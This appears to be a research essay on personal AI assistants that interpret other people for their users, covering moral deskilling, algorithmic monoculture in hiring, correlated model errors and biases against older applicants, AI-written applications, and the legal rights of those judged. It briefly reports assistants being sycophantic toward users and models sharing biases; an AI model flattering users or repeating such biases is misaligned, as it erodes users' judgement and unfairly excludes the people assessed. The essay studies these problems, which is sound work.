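The philosopher Shannon Vallor made the best-known argument that delegation could weaken moral judgement, an effect she called *moral deskilling*. As Hovd (2023) explains it in *Tools of war and virtue*, Vallor thinks people learn moral skills by habit, somewhat as they learn a craft. They need examples to follow, motivation, and enough practice in real situations, so the skills never form if machines take over those situations. Her main example is war, where she asks what wisdom the human supervisor of an autonomous weapon could offer if that person had never had to make such decisions.

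The argument assumes that moral judgement depends on practice and that the technology takes this practice away. *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, notes that the first assumption is controversial. Behaving well takes practice, but people might learn to judge well by reading and arguing. If so, an assistant that explained its view of a quarrel could teach the user something.

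Hovd disputes the second premise with the example of Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing civilians and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. Thompson had grown up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been a scout and active in his church. He brought that character to the war, so his moral skill didn't depend on experience of combat.

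This reply works well for weapons but less well for personal assistants. Hovd's case relies on people learning right from wrong in ordinary life, which is where personal assistants give their advice. Someone who starts asking an assistant at 15 how to treat her friends, her sister and her first boss may miss some of the practice Thompson had.

Few people have tested whether moral deskilling happens. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most work on moral deskilling consists of conceptual papers and narrative reviews. The exceptions it cites include a classroom study that found a modest effect, consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflection.

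#### The reply that people have always asked for advice

People have asked friends, parents and priests for advice about their quarrels for centuries without obviously losing the ability to judge for themselves. A chatbot's advice may be no more influential than theirs. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people judged whether to sacrifice one life to save five after reading advice attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The advice swayed them about as much whichever source it was attributed to.

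Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything wrong with deferring to others on moral questions. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of someone wondering whether it is acceptable to eat meat. Everyone agrees that she can trust a friend about whether animals suffer. Trusting the friend about whether eating them is wrong seems odder, perhaps because she ought to understand the reasons herself. Sliwa argues that moral testimony does not differ from other testimony in this way. On either view, understanding the reasons is useful in practice. If the assistant tells the traveller that she owes her colleague an apology, she may do the right thing today without being able to work it out next time.

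Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think that delegating to AI differs from consulting a doctor or lawyer because the AI's reasoning is opaque and nobody is professionally answerable for it. They also acknowledge that AI can help people who have no adviser or can't afford one. The contrast with professionals is fair, but a friend isn't professionally answerable either. A friend offers knowledge of the people involved and a willingness to disagree. She will also want advice in return, which an assistant never needs, and helping with her problems is practice at understanding people.

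#### The reply that some lost skills don't matter

Few people in rich countries can now grow enough food to live on. In *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, Green calls that kind of loss "partly a good thing" because it frees people for other work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) similarly argues that calculators brought large gains without the loss of knowledge it found with generative AI, because students still did the reasoning.

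Whether a lost skill matters depends largely on how often a person still needs it. Suppose the traveller makes 100 judgements about people in a month. Alone she would get 65 right, and her assistant is right 70% of the time. If she uses it for 80 of them, it gets 56 right, so she needs only 9 of the other 20 to match the 65 she would get alone. Her own accuracy could fall from 65% to 45% before she was worse off. But most judgements about people happen in conversation, with no time to consult anyone. If she uses the assistant for only 20, it gets 14 right, and she needs 51 of the other 80. A fall in her own accuracy from 65% to about 64% would then cancel the assistant's benefit.

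In the second case she also keeps most of her practice, so her skill may not fall at all. The danger is greater for someone who hands over one kind of judgement completely but still needs it occasionally. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises this concern about whichever narrow task people always delegate first. For users of assistants, that could be answering a hurt or angry message.

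Green uses airline pilots to show how to choose which skills to keep practising. Pilots use the autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight but land the plane themselves, because they would need that skill in an emergency. People who take their worst arguments to an AI and handle easy conversations themselves do the reverse. They may have good reason to, since advice is most useful for hard conversations, but they get the least practice at the conversations that require the most skill.

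### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to make the assistant less sycophantic by default. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that this would help a little, but that offering users a choice of style wouldn't, since most picked the sycophantic one. However, reducing sycophancy only addresses preference, and a neutral assistant that always supplies the interpretation could still leave the user with little to do.

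To protect skill, the assistant has to leave some of the work to the user. The maths experiment that Yao cites included a second version of the AI, a tutor that gave hints. It also raised marks during practice, but without the loss in the exam. Among software developers learning a new tool, those who asked an AI for explanations still learned it, while those who had it write or fix the code scored far lower on a quiz. (The developers chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.)

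An assistant could do something similar by asking, "What do you think he meant?" before giving its own reading. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes a philosophical case for this, arguing that users should weigh an AI's output together with their other evidence and so stay engaged. Surati and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a version for recruiters, who would explain their gut feeling about a candidate before seeing the AI's output. People may type anything to get past the question, as they do with approval requests.

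Prompting users to imagine the other person's view is popular but has weaker support. In the 25 experiments mentioned in the previous section, it was asking the other person that helped, so a better prompt would help the traveller ask her colleague. If she writes down her own guess first, his answer also shows her how accurate it was, which is feedback people usually don't get when they try to read others. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback was part of what made people reject more bad advice.

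Groups can also practise without an assistant. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports three pilots of structured activities for reflecting on and discussing a concrete case involving AI. Vallor would doubt that such practice is enough, because she thinks people learn virtues such as courage only where the consequences are real.

### What the developers' rules say

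The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a section on respecting real-world ties, under which the assistant should support users' connections with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. This covers the kind of shift in preference that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, but it doesn't cover cases where a user loses a skill but still has plenty of friends.

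Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude shouldn't flatter users or try to increase their engagement or reliance when this isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping the person find other sources of support.

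The test of what a person would endorse is sensible but hard to apply to judgements about people. Someone who asks for code has usually decided whether she wants to learn to program, but the traveller asking about "Noted" has probably never considered whether she wants to get better at reading her colleagues. A single question about an email also gives the assistant no sign that she depends on it.

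Compliance is also hard to check because OpenAI's published tests of its Model Spec grade single responses. A reply can be balanced and kind even if it is the fortieth the user has received that month. Ibrahim and colleagues call for evaluations that follow people over time. An assistant with memory could detect the pattern and mention it: "This is the eighth time you've asked me about his emails. Would it help to ask him how he prefers to discuss proposals?"

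## What happens to the people who are judged?

The colleague who wrote "Noted" doesn't know that the Denver traveller asked an assistant about his mood, so he can't correct a wrong answer. He may not lose much, because she will see him again and can change her mind. Someone looking for a room, a job or a date often gets no second chance. If everyone they approach uses an assistant that runs on the same model, they may also be misjudged in the same way each time.

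### When many users share one model

Suppose a suitable lodger applies to five households, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of suitable people. If the five judgements are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If all five households use the same model and it repeats its mistakes, the chance is 20%. Suitable applicants get an average of one wrong rejection each in both cases, but with the shared model, all the wrong rejections fall on one in five of them.

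Using different models helps only with the mistakes they don't share. Suppose 10% of suitable applicants have something in their application that leads every model to reject them, and the models' other mistakes are independent. Each household still wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, but the chance that all five reject a given suitable applicant is just over 10%.

Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that it excludes fewer people than it seems to. If twelve people want ten rooms, two will go without, however the households offering them choose. Using the same model changes which two miss out but not how many, because a household whose first choice has gone elsewhere will take the next person on the list.

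They accept that the argument fails if everyone above a fixed score gets in, because the number of places then depends on the scores. Much of a personal assistant's work is closer to that case. An assistant that screens calls or filters messages from strangers has no quota to fill, so when every assistant blocks the same caller, no place opens up for someone else.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse choices

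A shared model can also harm the people who use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still hire worse applicants than if both had used their own judgement. In the paper's model, the firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm uses either its own ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

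In an invented case, two of three applicants are equally suitable and the third is unsuitable. The algorithm is much less likely to put the unsuitable applicant first.

| Position of the unsuitable applicant | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a firm's own ranking | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| In the algorithm's ranking | 5% | 45% | 50% |

The next table gives a firm's chance of hiring the unsuitable applicant.

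| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 24.0% | 26.6% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 13.5% | 25.0% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other firm does. But if both firms use it, each has a 25% chance of a bad hire, compared with 24% if neither does. This is because the second firm to hire takes the second name on the same list, which is the unsuitable applicant 45% of the time. If both firms use their own rankings instead, the second firm reassesses the two remaining applicants and hires the unsuitable one 28% of the time.

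Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate algorithm will create this trap if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either must be better, on average, than the second choice on the same list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. "Welfare" in their theorem means the total quality of the people hired, so it doesn't count how the applicants fare.

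The trap requires an algorithm only somewhat better than the firms' own judgement. A nearly perfect algorithm would also get the second candidate right, and both firms would gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan add that one algorithm could average many independent assessments. In their simulations, such an algorithm chose slightly better people than separate algorithms did.

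They find it more worrying that a shared algorithm may stop learning about the people it overlooks. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a platform may rank it lower, and nobody discovers that the person was a good candidate. If recruiters used separate sources of information, another recruiter might still have found them. The same lack of feedback keeps a single user from noticing the suitable people her assistant rejected, but here it affects a whole market.

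### How alike are current models?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

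They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked people independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But some of the 20% may have been a poor fit for the job, so the figure doesn't measure wrongful exclusion.

The models in that experiment date from around 2024. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 500 candidates for ten jobs. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means identical. The researchers had chosen half the candidates to fit the job better, so competent evaluators should largely agree. Still, if one of these models ranks an applicant low, another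 probably will too.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten small open models choose between two applicants for the same job, to separate agreement about merit from shared bias. They tested each model before and after *post-training*, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. It would be about 1% if the models chose independently at random, and 50% if they always made the same choice, since one of the two applicants always loses.

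Most of the increase came from models agreeing about skills and experience, which is what an employer would want. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The rate of near-universal rejection was 20.1% for people aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35. Bone and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of large US employers, in which discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly from firm to firm. Someone facing one biased employer could apply to another, but this helps less if every employer's software has the same bias.

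A shared model also has advantages for some applicants. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, each firm had one job to fill. When all the firms used the same model, the people who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under the shared model, but multiplied it by seven when firms chose at random. The smaller advantage from extra applications is fairer to people without the time to apply everywhere, but it also means that someone the model has misjudged gains little by applying elsewhere.

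These experiments all concern hiring, and personal assistants may differ more in their judgements. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect convergence to depend on how few companies supply the models, how similar their outputs are, and how closely people follow the advice. They suggest that varied prompts, personalisation, culturally diverse models, checks that challenge the first answer, and users' own distrust could weaken convergence. They offer no measurements. Personalisation ought to reduce convergence when users choose lodgers, because a nurse who works nights and a piano teacher need different lodgers. It would help much less with a judgement such as "this person seems unreliable", which both users would count against the applicant.

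### How people adapt to being judged

People emphasise their analytical side and play down their intuition when they think an AI will assess them, according to 12 studies with 13,342 people in *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025). In one study, the researchers posted two jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that were identical except that an AI would assess applicants for one and a person would assess them for the other. Applicants rated themselves an average of 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical when an AI would assess them, and 4.02 when a person would. People seem to assume, perhaps wrongly, that AI values analysis most.

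Someone who doesn't know that an assistant is assessing them can't adapt in this way, so the assistant may get a more natural picture of a prospective lodger. But the lodger loses the chance to explain a gap in her rental history that a person would have asked about.

Applicants also have AI write for them, which can make their applications less informative. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted who would finish the job successfully. After people began using AI to write proposals, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted successful completion.

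Galdin and Silbert estimate that if written applications carried no information, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation of what could happen on the site. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also found that cover letters had become less informative, but it found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages.

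AI help can also make applications more informative if experts benefit from it more than novices do. Suppose an expert's letter would score 8 without AI and a novice's would score 5. If AI adds 3 points to the expert's letter and 1 to the novice's, the scores become 11 and 6, and the difference is easier to see. If it adds 1 point to the expert's and 3 to the novice's, the scores become 9 and 8, and the evaluator can hardly tell the letters apart.

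*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill et al., 2026) found that ChatGPT can make it harder or easier to tell experts from novices by their writing. In 2023, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches in one field they had worked in and another they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Recruiters and investors estimated whether each writer was an expert. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% on average. But when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and the evaluators became more accurate, possibly because those experts knew the English terms of their trade and could direct ChatGPT better.

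The evaluators in that experiment knew which texts the writers could have written with ChatGPT. They also became 6% to 9% more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check. If households react the same way, AI-written introductions could lead them to ask prospective lodgers for more references and personal data.

When AI also does the judging, the model an applicant used can affect the outcome. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reported the first evidence that models favour CVs they wrote themselves. Pagan and colleagues then had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates. Letters from two small models that can run free on a laptop did worst. In the most unfavourable pairing of writers and evaluator, about 2 of 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one because of the model that wrote their letter. The preferences were much smaller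 when the evaluator also saw the CV. Even so, applicants have an incentive to find out which model's writing the evaluators prefer, although this is unrelated to their ability to do the job.

### How people react to outsourced messages

Using AI to write personal messages can make others think less of the sender. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used AI for various tasks. Those who used it for love letters, apologies or wedding vows seemed less caring, authentic and trustworthy, and lazier. This happened even when they finished the message themselves, gave good reasons and were open about using AI. Participants objected much less to AI-written code or schedules. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, adds that people were still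 judged more harshly when the writing was good.

The researchers' explanation is that effort shows how much someone cares. If so, the traveller can probably let her assistant draft a note about when she'll be back in the office, but should write an apology to her colleague herself. The studies measured people's impressions of those who use AI. They didn't test whether relationships suffer, or how people feel when they learn that someone asked an AI to interpret them.

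When software writes people's messages, it is harder to infer how the senders feel. If a colleague's email software suggested "Noted" and he tapped it, the curt wording is weak evidence of his mood. An assistant trained on emails that people wrote themselves could mistake the style of another company's software for irritation.

### What rights do they have?

The law protects a job applicant much better than someone a private person is assessing.

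| Law | Employer with a screening tool | Private person with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Restricts significant decisions that software makes alone | Exempts purely personal or household use |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Applies if the employer buys a report on the applicant from a company that compiles them | Applies to a landlord who buys a tenant report, but not to someone who asks an assistant about a date |
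| US employment discrimination law | Generally applies from 15 employees, or 20 for age discrimination | Doesn't cover the choice of friends or dates |
| EU AI Act | Treats recruitment tools as high-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Places no user duties on personal, non-professional use |

Under the GDPR, an organisation can let software alone make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can contest the result, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. These rules can still apply when an employee clicks "reject". In 2023, the EU's top court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

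The exemption for personal use is narrow. The same court ruled in 2014 that it didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. If the traveller worked in Berlin, her question about a colleague might not be purely personal either. The exemption also doesn't cover the company that provides the assistant, so the colleague may have a right to see what that company holds about him. To use that right, he would have to suspect that the company held something, and the company would have to find him in another person's chats.

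In the US, an employer that wants to reject an applicant because of a purchased background report must first give the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can then dispute mistakes. An employer that asks a chatbot to rank the CVs it received probably hasn't bought such a report, so these duties wouldn't apply. Discrimination law would still apply, whether a person or a program did the ranking. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, says that employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let his age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

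New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates, and Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. But Kim and colleagues note that researchers have rarely examined how often different firms' tools make the same decisions. Five tools could each pass an audit and still all reject the same people.

The EU AI Act will require companies that make recruitment tools to manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use such a tool, and people will be able to ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.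 The Act already bans most use of AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, but the ban doesn't cover guessing a colleague's mood from the text of an email.

### Should private assistants face similar rules?

The best argument against regulating private use is that people are free to choose their friends and partners for any reason, including a bad one, and to ask anyone for advice. Enforcing a duty to be fair would mean inspecting private conversations. A duty to notify the person judged could also be dangerous, for example if someone asks an assistant whether her partner's behaviour is abusive and he is told that she asked.

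An assistant's mistakes can spread much further than a friend's. A friend who distrusts people with gaps in their rental history affects a few households, but a popular model with the same bias could affect lodgers across a whole city, none of whom would know why nobody replied. The company has little commercial reason to treat these people well, because they aren't its customers. Legal protection also depends on what the assistant is used for, so a prospective flatmate has far fewer rights than a job applicant, even if the same assistant judges both in the same way.

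Putting the duties on the companies that make assistants would answer much of the privacy objection. Regulators could have them test their models on invented lodgers, callers and dates, which requires no access to anyone's chats. Bone and colleagues propose standard audits that measure how closely different employers' biases match, and regulators could audit assistants in the same way. Regulators could also limit what an assistant stores about people who never agreed to use it. For example, requiring the assistant to delete its guess about the colleague when the conversation ends would stop one misreading of "Noted" from affecting every later answer about him.
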